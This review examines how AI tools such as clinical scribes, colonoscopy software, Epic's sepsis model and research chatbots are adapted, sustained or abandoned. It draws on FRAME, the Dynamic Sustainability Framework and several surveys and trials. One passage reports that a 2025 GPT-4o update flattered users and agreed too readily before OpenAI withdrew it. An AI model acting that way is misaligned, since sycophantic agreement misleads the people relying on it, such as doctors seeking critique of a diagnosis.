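Each round was a Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle, in which a team tests a planned change and acts on the results. The team made simple changes at the end of a round and saved more complex ones for a new version, MediVoice 2.0. Transcription was slow at first but became faster. The scribe worked well in English, Mandarin and Malay but less well in Hokkien and Cantonese, and it worked poorly when speakers mixed languages or wore masks.

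In the tests, doctors who type into a template during the visit found the scribe less useful. Nurses, who often examine patients first and write afterwards, said that it saved time and helped them remember details. By August 2025 MediVoice had 1,048 users, of whom only 9 per cent were physicians. The largest group, at 43 per cent, were administrative and support staff, who used it mainly for meeting minutes. By February 2026 it had 3,919 users, in a health system with more than 18,000 staff.

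This growth does not prove that redesigning the product increased its use. The health system's training, its user champions and a group it set up for users to share experiences may also have contributed. The total does not separate regular users from people who tried MediVoice once. Some of the report's authors work for the health system.

Some problems lay outside the app. Users had to transfer its text to the health record themselves, and clinical areas restricted access to microphones. Better software alone could not remove these obstacles, which supports Leonard-Barton's view that the organisation has to change as well.

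### Fidelity and the case against treating drift as loss

A trial shows the results of using one version of a tool or programme in a particular way. The argument for fidelity is that staff who alter an effective programme may remove the part that made it work. The argument for adaptation is that a programme may do little good in a place it doesn't fit. Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, cite research that supports both arguments. Adapting a programme to a particular population, especially a minority group, can improve engagement and clinical results, while removing key elements may make it less effective.

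In their 2013 Dynamic Sustainability Framework, David Chambers, Russell Glasgow and Kurt Stange challenged the strict view of fidelity, which counts any departure from a programme's manual as a loss. They objected to two common assumptions. "Program drift" is the assumption that people benefit less from a programme when its delivery departs from the manual, and "voltage drop" is the assumption that benefits shrink as a programme moves from trials into ordinary use. Both imply that a programme can't improve on the version tested in the trial.

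Chambers and colleagues argued that programmes, workplaces and the wider health system all keep changing, so a programme that stays the same may fit less and less well. An organisation should therefore keep measuring results and making improvements for as long as it uses the programme.

This argument is persuasive for AI scribes, because there is no reason to think doctors use a scribe in the best way in its first month. But it depends heavily on measurement, because a doctor who stops reading drafts carefully has also changed the way she works. She saves time, may like the scribe more, and looks like a success in the usage logs. Only someone who compared her notes with what the patient said would find the extra errors. One physician at Davis admitted that they perhaps trusted the scribe too much.

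The dispute is mostly about how much evidence a change requires, and when. A doctor shouldn't need proof before rearranging the headings of a note, as long as someone watches for problems afterwards. But a hospital should want strong evidence before it lets doctors sign notes without checking them, because that check is the main protection against a wrong dose in the record.

### FRAME: recording what changed

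Nobody can tell which changes help without a record of them. FRAME is a scheme for recording changes. Stirman and colleagues expanded it from a 2013 version by examining 170 articles and 55 interviews with mental health providers and administrators. They call any change a "modification" and reserve "adaptation" for deliberate, planned changes.

FRAME has eight elements. The table applies them to the physician at Davis who began to announce each topic aloud.

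| Element | Coding |
|---|---|
| When and how it happened | During implementation, after the physician had started using the scribe |
| Planned or unplanned | Probably unplanned, in reaction to disorganised notes |
| Who decided | The physician |
| What changed | The way the physician spoke during visits; the software stayed the same |
| Level of delivery | One practitioner |
| Nature of the change | Added an element: spoken signposts |
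| Relationship to fidelity | Unknown |
| Reasons | To make the notes clearer, because the scribe had run separate topics together |

Fidelity is the hardest element to code. Another physician at Davis recalled being told just to carry on with the visit, with no need to dictate. The signposts depart from the core of using a scribe if that core is natural conversation, but if it is an accurate note that the doctor has checked, they preserve it and probably improve the result. Stirman and colleagues mention a proposal to define core elements by their function rather than their form, which would make the signposts consistent with fidelity. They also provide the code "unknown" for cases that neither theory nor evidence can settle. That seems the right choice until someone tests which parts of using a scribe are essential.

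The reasons for adaptations are also awkward to classify. FRAME groups them into factors concerning patients, providers, organisations and society, and a fault in the tool itself does not clearly fit any of these groups.

The changes to MediVoice are easier to classify. Stirman and colleagues do not count a change made through a Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle as reactive, even if it responds to an unexpected problem, because the team has decided on it systematically.

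Schøler, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) used the scheme in a study that did not involve AI, *Adaptations and modifications to the 15-method in Danish general practice*. They interviewed 28 professionals at 12 practices about a programme for discussing alcohol with patients, and found four changes. One practice used the programme as a general way of thinking about alcohol, another condensed its materials, a third altered the screening, and a fourth merged the programme with its existing procedures. Two of the four changes were unplanned, and two were consistent with fidelity.

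Other changes may have gone unreported. Stirman and colleagues warn that people do not always notice when they have modified a programme, and they consider direct observation the best way to detect changes, although it takes a lot of work. Studies may also be difficult to compare because Schøler and colleagues use "modification" for a change that may damage a programme's integrity, whereas Stirman and colleagues use it for any change.

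FRAME records changes but doesn't show whether they help. Stirman and colleagues hope that researchers will link types of change to results, but warn against confusing the effect of a change with the effect of whatever prompted it. For example, a doctor may use signposts because her patients often have many problems at once. Her notes could then be less clear than her colleagues' even though the signposts have improved them.

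### When the supplier changes the tool

Suppliers make some changes to an AI tool without any decision by its users or their organisation. In *Technologies-in-Practice*, a 1999 version of her argument, Orlikowski gives the example of a word processor that works differently after an upgrade, so people have to change their habits. When a supplier updates a language model, the text it produces may change even though the screen looks the same.

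In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company said its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

A doctor who asked ChatGPT to criticise a diagnosis during those days might have received more agreement than the week before. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account was not about medical use. But no hospital had decided on the change, and a hospital that did not know which doctors used ChatGPT could not have warned them.

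In FRAME's terms, the supplier planned this change, but for users it was unplanned. Interviews would be a poor way to detect it, since people cannot report a change they do not know about. Stirman and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to identify modifications reliably when nobody has fully described and tested the original. This limitation is serious for a chatbot, which can answer the same question differently even when its supplier has changed nothing.

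Fidelity could mean keeping the version that researchers tested. A hospital might try to require this in its contract, but it would then miss improvements, and AI companies eventually retire old models. Building a scribe in-house gives only partial protection. The health system in Singapore controls MediVoice but not the underlying model, Claude 3.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models.

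A better question is whether a new version does the job at least as well as the old one. Vestre Viken tested its fracture software on its own images before relying on it. A hospital could keep a similar set of recorded visits, with patients' permission, and repeat the test after every update.

Small changes would still be hard to detect. If 2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and an update doubles this to 4 per cent, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see one extra faulty draft every two and a half days, which is easy to overlook. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a hospital would need to check about 1,100 drafts from each version. It would need fewer if it ran both versions on the same recordings and both tended to fail on the same difficult ones.

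Fidelity also concerns what users do. Clinicians who check every draft after an update are still following their training, but they may be looking for the wrong mistakes. A doctor who has learned that her AI scribe confuses drug names but never leaves out an allergy will concentrate on the drug names. If an update corrects the names but starts omitting allergies, her experience makes her more likely to miss the omissions. Suppliers and hospitals therefore need to tell users what has changed as well as test the software.

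The Dynamic Sustainability Framework suits supplier updates better than a fixed protocol because it is designed for continual change. But it works best when the organisation that measures the results also chooses the changes, and a hospital does not choose its supplier's updates. If updates are very frequent, users may also have too little steady use between them to learn what each one has done.

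### Adaptation or misuse?

Some researchers describe use as "faithful" or "unfaithful" according to how closely it matches what the designers built in. Orlikowski thinks this distinction gives too much weight to the design. Her examples include the World Wide Web, which began as a way for physicists to share research. Nearly everything people now do on the web would count as unfaithful if judged by that original purpose.

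A better test is whether the safeguards for the original use still work for the new one. MediVoice is a clinical scribe, but most of its users in August 2025 were not doctors or nurses, and many used it to take minutes. People at a meeting can correct the minutes, and the minutes don't normally affect any patient's treatment. This seems a useful adaptation as long as everyone present knows about the recording.

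One physician at Davis assumed that the scribe could process Pashto, which the physician did not speak. Unless an interpreter repeated everything in English, the physician could not compare the draft with what the patient had said, so checking the note before signing it would provide little protection, even if the scribe handled Pashto well.

Another physician thought the rules excluded psychiatric matters but did not always pause the recording when they came up. The physician was not sure of the rule, and others at Davis knew of no policy beyond asking the patient's permission. If the rule did exist, failing to pause was misuse even if the note was accurate, because patients and the hospital rely on doctors to keep such limits.

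A doctor can also misuse a tool while using it for its intended purpose. One interviewee described a note in which a primary care doctor made recommendations that would normally require a surgical specialist's assessment. The interviewee inferred from this that AI had produced the text and that the doctor had not edited it properly. If so, the doctor used the scribe as intended, to draft a note, but signed the draft without checking it adequately.

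The intended purpose of a medical device also matters legally, because British and European regulators assess a device for the purpose its manufacturer declares. General practitioners who use an AI scribe for diagnosis may therefore be using it in a way nobody has assessed, even if its suggestions are good. Someone other than the individual doctor should examine a new use first, although not every new use is unsafe.

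Managers in the software company's support department could see that staff were writing calls down on paper, and could judge the results. Hospital managers are less likely to see how a doctor uses an AI scribe behind a closed door. If they punish every departure from the instructions, doctors will stop mentioning them, and the managers will not learn which ones are useful and which are dangerous.

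## Abandonment: who stops, why, and whether stopping is failure

One physician at Davis gave the AI scribe back. In the supplier's log, this would look much like a long holiday, a new job or a switch to a rival product, because the recordings stop in each case. To tell whether a tool has failed, researchers need to know who decided to stop, why, and what the clinician did instead.

### Kinds of non-use

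| Kind | Example with an AI scribe | What the usage log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Never starting | A doctor has a licence but no time to set up the scribe | An account with no recordings |
| Trying once | A doctor records one visit, dislikes the note and goes back to typing | One recording, which counts as first use |
| Stopping | A doctor uses the scribe for months, then gives it up | Recordings that tail off or end |
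| Switching | A doctor replaces one scribe with another | An end in one supplier's log and a start in another's |
| Withdrawal by the institution | A hospital ends its contract | Everyone's recordings end on the same day |

Only someone who has started using a tool can abandon it, so a doctor who never sets it up is a separate case. Trying a tool once is harder to classify. Strictly, it is first use followed by abandonment, but a trial is meant to let people reject a tool before committing much to it. A doctor who switches tools stops using a product but continues the same kind of work with another. If half of a hospital's doctors left one AI scribe for a better one, the first supplier's retention would be very poor, even though the doctors were still using AI to take notes as much as before.

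De-implementation is the deliberate removal of a practice, usually because it is harmful, useless or worse than an alternative. An organisation can end the practice altogether, use it less, limit it to certain patients or replace it. The unproven use of lidocaine after heart attacks was a clear candidate. Staff have to break a habit and may need persuading that the old practice did no good. Abandonment doesn't require anyone to judge that a tool is bad, and people can give up a good one simply because a free trial has ended.

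### One launch date for 2,400 clinicians

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned on Microsoft's AI scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025. According to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, 1,223 of them, about half, had used it by the end of March, and 1,032 of those had used it in the previous 30 days. The other 191 may have given up, but many doctors at a teaching hospital spend little time in clinic, so some may have had no visits to record.

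In the last week of March, clinicians used the scribe for 20.1 per cent of visit notes, up from 4.2 per cent in the week before the launch. The total includes notes by clinicians who had never tried it. If users wrote about half of all notes, they used the scribe for roughly 40 per cent of their own.

The reasons for never trying the scribe differed from the reasons for stopping. Some clinicians who had never tried it lacked an iPhone or the time to set it up. Others thought their way of working was already efficient, or did not want AI to write their notes. Those who had stopped, or who used it for only some visits, complained mainly about the notes. Some were used to copying the previous note forward, which the scribe did not support. Others found that it worked badly for patients who had many problems at once, or missed the nuances of consent discussions.

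This list of possible reasons is useful, but it doesn't show how common each one was. The team gathered the reasons from feedback, survey comments and visits to clinics, and its survey went only to people who had used the scribe at least once. The team also listed stopping and partial use together. A doctor who decides to use the scribe for simple visits and type the notes for complicated ones has made a sensible choice and is still using the tool.

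In the survey, 91 per cent of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe. But only 209 of the 947 clinicians invited replied, so this is about 190 people, or 8 per cent of those with access.

Vanderbilt did not regard use by half its clinicians as a failure. It had bought a licence that covered everyone and wanted to offer help with paperwork to anyone who would benefit. It recovered about 40 per cent of the cost by ending contracts for virtual scribes and relying less on in-person scribes. Some clinicians said that the AI saved them little time compared with a good human scribe. Once the human scribes have gone, those clinicians may keep using the AI because the only alternative is to type the notes themselves. High retention would then be weak evidence of the AI's quality.

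### British general practitioners who stopped

The best evidence on people who stopped comes from *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 598 general practitioners (GPs) in September and October 2025. Of these, 240 (40 per cent) were using an AI scribe, 136 (23 per cent) had used one in the past and 222 (37 per cent) never had. More than a third of those who had ever used a scribe had stopped, compared with 9 per cent of those who took one up in the Virginia emergency departments.

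Past users could give several reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Number of past users | Share of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from the practice | 44 | 32% |
| Legal risk and liability | 38 | 28% |
| Scribe no longer available | 24 | 18% |
| Concerns about using AI scribes | 20 | 15% |
| High cost | 20 | 15% |
| Lack of perceived benefit | 13 | 10% |
| Official request to stop | 12 | 9% |
| Negative media reports | 5 | 4% |

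Other reasons included a change of workplace, the end of a trial and a broken microphone. Of the 136 people, 88 (65 per cent) intended to use a scribe again, 40 were unsure and only eight did not intend to. Most may therefore have paused their use rather than abandoned it, although people who intend to return do not always do so.

The rest of the survey supports the idea that organisations matter. Of the 80 GPs who said they used a particular scribe because their practice had commissioned it, 17 (21 per cent) had stopped, compared with 119 of the other 296 (40 per cent). Similarly, 22 per cent of GPs whose scribe was built into the practice's computer system had stopped, compared with 47 per cent of those whose scribe was not. But current users may have started more recently, when more practices were buying and connecting scribes, and so had less time to stop. A single survey cannot separate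 these explanations.

Few GPs cited a lack of benefit, which is encouraging for suppliers, but the true number may be higher because the questionnaire had no option for errors or slow editing, two of the complaints at Vanderbilt. A GP who stopped for either reason would have had to choose "concerns", "lack of perceived benefit" or "other". Even so, at most 33 people, or 24 per cent, chose either of the first two. The continuance model, in which disappointment leads people to stop, therefore seems to fit only a minority of cases.

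How clinicians got their scribes could explain the contrast with Vanderbilt. The hospital there had already bought and approved the scribe and connected it to the health record, so the main remaining reason to stop was the quality of the notes. Of the British past users, 70 per cent had chosen a scribe on a colleague's recommendation and only 12 per cent because their practice had commissioned it, so many would have had to sort out support, payment and liability themselves.

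The survey gives little information about switching between scribes. GPs named 34 different products, and the 240 current users made about 400 product mentions in total, which means many of them had used more than one. But Derksen and colleagues did not report how many had left one scribe for another, and anyone who had would count as a current user.

### The letter of June 2025

NHS England sent its letter against unapproved scribes on 9 June 2025, three months before the survey. The letter required practices to assess the risks to patients' safety and data before using a scribe, according to *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), guidance from Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs.

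Only 12 past users said an official request had led them to stop. The letter may have influenced more people through its warning about liability, since 38 gave legal risk as a reason. But past users had stopped an average of 6.6 months before the survey, which was before the letter. The dates varied so widely that this average does not show how many stopped after the letter.

By January 2026 the official message had changed. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) urged organisations to use a new register of 19 suppliers that had self-certified as meeting its requirements. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* later listed 30, and leaves checks and decisions to each local organisation.

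A GP who stopped using an unapproved AI scribe in June and started using a listed one the following January would have followed the official advice both times, but a study that ended in December would have counted that GP as having abandoned AI scribes.

### Uses to stop and limits of the sample

Sometimes a practice should stop one use of a tool and keep the rest. Of the 216 current users who described what they did with their scribe, 20 (9 per cent) used it for help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses or checking a treatment plan. Eight used it for help with prescriptions. A practice could forbid these uses and keep the scribe for notes, a partial de-implementation. It could not tell from usage figures whether the rule had worked, because a consultation counts the same whether the scribe drafted a note or suggested a diagnosis.

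Derksen and colleagues' sample is a weak guide to how many British GPs use scribes. They recruited it through a market research company and paid each GP £20. Men made up 58 per cent of the sample but 41 per cent of GPs in England, and 72 per cent of the sample was under 45, compared with 57 per cent of GPs. Weighting the answers by sex and role changed the figures only slightly, to 43 per cent current users and 21 per cent past users. But GPs who join an online research panel may be unusually keen on technology, and weighting can't correct for that.

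Other surveys suggest that 40 per cent is too high. In the August 2025 survey of British GPs, the figure was 14 per cent, and use is very unlikely to have nearly tripled in a month. In a survey of 2,108 GPs that Derksen and colleagues cite, 28 per cent used AI tools of any kind.

Only 136 people gave reasons for stopping, so the order of the top two reasons could easily be due to chance. The gap between lack of support and lack of benefit is too wide to be due to chance.

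### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Studies of adoption usually treat lasting use as success and stopping as failure, but lasting use could also do harm if people lose the ability to work without the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

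Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of 28 years' experience at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

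| Period | Examinations | At least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Comparing only people who already use a tool can be misleading, as the last row shows. After its introduction, AI seemed to raise detection by 2.9 points, although a difference this size could be due to chance. Yet the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had AI. If AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, it will look more valuable the more skill they lose. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials.

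Critics doubt that the doctors had lost any skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also questions whether people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months.

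Workload rose mainly because Poland's colonoscopy screening programme was suspended in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Both the pace of work and the mix of patients may therefore have changed soon after AI was introduced. Workload could even explain all three detection rates, if the busier schedule lowered detection by six percentage points and AI restored about three of them. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

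Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept that performance fell but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on other parts, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on checking that the camera covers the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or gives misleading results. The study did not measure where the doctors focused, so skill reallocation is also a hypothesis. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

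*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they had stopped, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

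| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate but allows one of about five points. The trial also ran for more than three years, so improvement with practice could have hidden a small loss.

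Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital would need to worry most about the software failing suddenly, because doctors who rely on it would have had no time to readjust.

None of the AI scribe studies described so far tested whether doctors write worse notes, or reason less well, when the scribe is unavailable. The worry is reasonable because, as Derksen and colleagues observe, writing a note can help a doctor think through a case. Doctors who had lost the habit of writing notes would also find it harder to stop using the scribe, so this harm could increase retention.

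Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. Under such a plan, not using the tool at times would be part of using it well.

### A sepsis model that hospitals were slow to replace

Organisations can also keep a poor tool for years. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. The model alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

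University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent.

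Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted.

The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight people to find one case. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That benefit would have come with alerts for several thousand people who did not have sepsis. The model also did much better at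 some hospitals than at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47 to 83 per cent across earlier tests.

Michigan's own hospital had already paused the alerts once, during the first wave of COVID-19, because nurses reported more of them than they could handle. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Alerts per patient more than doubled, partly because the remaining patients were sicker. The hospital was right to listen to the nurses even if the model was no less accurate than before.

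Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 65–84% | 82–92% |
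| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, although about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. Each health system had first tuned it on its own past patients, so the results do not show how well it works without tuning. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

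All four health systems used the first version for alerts until they switched. At Michigan, the data on the new version begin in November 2024, more than three years after the hospital's own researchers published their criticism. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

Wong and colleagues do not explain why so many had kept the original. Tuning a new model takes staff time, and many health systems introduce such tools without testing them locally, so some may not know how badly theirs performs. By a simple measure of sustained use, all of these organisations count as successes. Individual nurses may have stopped using the model long ago by ignoring its alerts, but they can't turn it off, and it still produces scores every 15 minutes.

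Hospitals would find it easier to remove a poor tool if they decided before launch what would make them stop using it. For a sepsis model, a hospital could set a minimum share of correct alerts to be met after six months, and give a named person responsibility for checking it and authority to switch the alerts off. The hospital would also need to maintain another way of spotting sepsis and have staff keep practising without the model.

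## Academic research: tools that scholars take up on their own

A scientist who uses a chatbot has usually chosen it herself, whereas a hospital chooses the sepsis model its nurses use. The scientist can stop using the chatbot at any time, and her university may never know. The rules that matter most to her often come from journals and research funders.

Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2024. Only 27 per cent thought they had adequate training, and only 22 per cent of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. These findings may still fit acceptance models, in which people use what they find useful, because perceived usefulness concerns performance at work, and universities judge scientists partly by how much they publish. A tool can help a career without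 improving the research, and Aiken et al. blame incentives that reward speed and volume.

### Fitting a hospital framework to a research group

Frameworks such as CFIR and NASSS distinguish between the people who use a tool, their organisation and the wider system. A research group has all three levels, but they relate to each other differently.

| Level | In a hospital | In a research group | Where the match fails |
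|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Clinicians, patients | Group leader, students, co-authors | Co-authors may work elsewhere under other rules, and nobody corresponds to the patient |
| Organisation | The hospital | The group, department or university | None of them decides whether the finished work is acceptable |
| Wider system | Regulators, insurers, professional bodies | Journals, funders, disciplines | They deal with scientists directly, one paper or grant at a time |

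Suppose a doctoral student uses a chatbot to write the code for an analysis. Her supervisor doesn't know, a co-author at another university checks the results, and the journal requires authors to disclose any use of AI. Her university may have paid for the chatbot, but the journal decides whether to accept the paper, and it has no say in how she works for the rest of the year. Outside rules usually reach hospital doctors through their employer, often before they use a tool, whereas the journal's rule may reach the student only when she submits the finished paper.

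CFIR's line between the inner and outer settings doesn't fit academic research well, wherever it is drawn. If the research group is the inner setting, journals belong to the outer one. Yet the people who review for journals and sit on conference committees are scientists in the same field, so researchers help make the rules they follow.

Reviewers and readers are the closest equivalent to patients, because they are affected by a tool they did not choose. They also have to check its output, which patients rarely do. The frameworks still apply to individual scientists, whose beliefs, skills and spare time matter much as doctors' do.

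### What 637 scientists reported

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain for a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT. Nearly half said they used AI every day. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46.6 per cent used AI tools intensively, 30.6 per cent frequently, 15.5 per cent sometimes and 7.2 per cent rarely or never. The team recruited participants through online panels, which may attract frequent users.

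Scientists also reported saving just under seven hours a week, and said they put most of it back into research. That figure is the average among those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all the scientists must be lower. If one in five saved nothing, for example, it would be about five and a half hours.

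Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the physicians at UCSF showed how unreliable such estimates can be.

AI companies have better records of use, and some have begun to publish them. Codreanu and colleagues also analysed about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji examined over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers in *Science at the Frontier* (2026). Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision.

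That last figure is a poor measure of how carefully scientists check answers, because they may test an answer outside the chat or discard it. The sample also contains only people who had enrolled in the plan, and 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Each company has data only on its own product, so it can't tell scientists who switch to another tool from those who stop using AI.

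### When the bottleneck moves to a later stage

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 44 per cent of scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said that it had shrunk.

If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and comes up with 12, its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a year, because the laboratory can still test only ten. It might manage an eleventh if its scientists use the time AI saves them to run more experiments, but not if the limit is equipment or the time cells take to grow.

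This matters for lasting use because a tool's value depends on what is scarce. Brisbane's imaging tool became less useful once the backlog of scans shrank. Similarly, once a laboratory has years of untested ideas, another one is worth little unless it is better than those already waiting. Scientists might then stop asking AI for ideas and ask it to rank the ones they have. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that Codreanu expects this use to grow. Counting messages would not reveal the change.

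Scientists should keep using AI for reading and writing longer, because it saves them time whether or not their experiments go any faster. Individual use could therefore stay high for years without much increase in discoveries. But the continuance model suggests that a biologist who expected AI to double her findings may be disappointed and stop using it.

If the argument about bottlenecks is right, lasting use should also differ between fields. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Scientists who can test ideas by computer should therefore keep using AI to generate them for longer than those who need a laboratory. The survey can't test this because respondents answered it only once.

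It is also unclear how much of the backlog is worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, the bottleneck is smaller than it appears, since nobody would have tested them anyway. About half the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could fill the backlog with ideas that are easy to propose but not very important.

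### Estimating AI use from the words in papers

Researchers can also estimate AI use without asking scholars, because chatbots favour certain words. They measure the share of papers that contain such a word, use data from the years before ChatGPT to project what that share would have been without AI, and attribute the excess to AI.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50 per cent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 per cent predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022. The gap implies that AI had a part in at least 17 per cent of abstracts. This is a minimum because many abstracts that were written or edited with a chatbot don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway.

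A little algebra gives a higher minimum. Let *q* be the observed share of papers with the word, *h* the share expected in human writing, *m* the share among AI-assisted papers and *β* the proportion of papers that had AI help. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) ÷ (*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*). For "these", this minimum is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25 per cent.

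Combining many words raises the minimum further. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) combined rare marker words and arrived at a minimum of 11 per cent of abstracts in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues start from 379 words, try sets of different sizes, and keep the one that gives the highest minimum without too much statistical noise. Almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one word from that set, so they treat *m* as close to 1 and the minimum as an estimate. They applied this method to nearly 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

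| Part of the biomedical paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |

The 89 per cent figure includes any paper in which AI helped with even a single paragraph, so the share of text written with AI could be much lower. Longer sections are also more likely to contain detectable signs of chatbot use. In extracts of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

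The estimates varied more by country than by section. In 2025 the estimate was 85 per cent for papers whose first author worked in South Korea, 82 per cent for China and 28 per cent for the UK. It was 37 per cent for all countries with mostly native English speakers combined and 72 per cent for the rest of the world. Rogers's concept of relative advantage would predict this gap, since a chatbot saves more work for someone writing in a second language.

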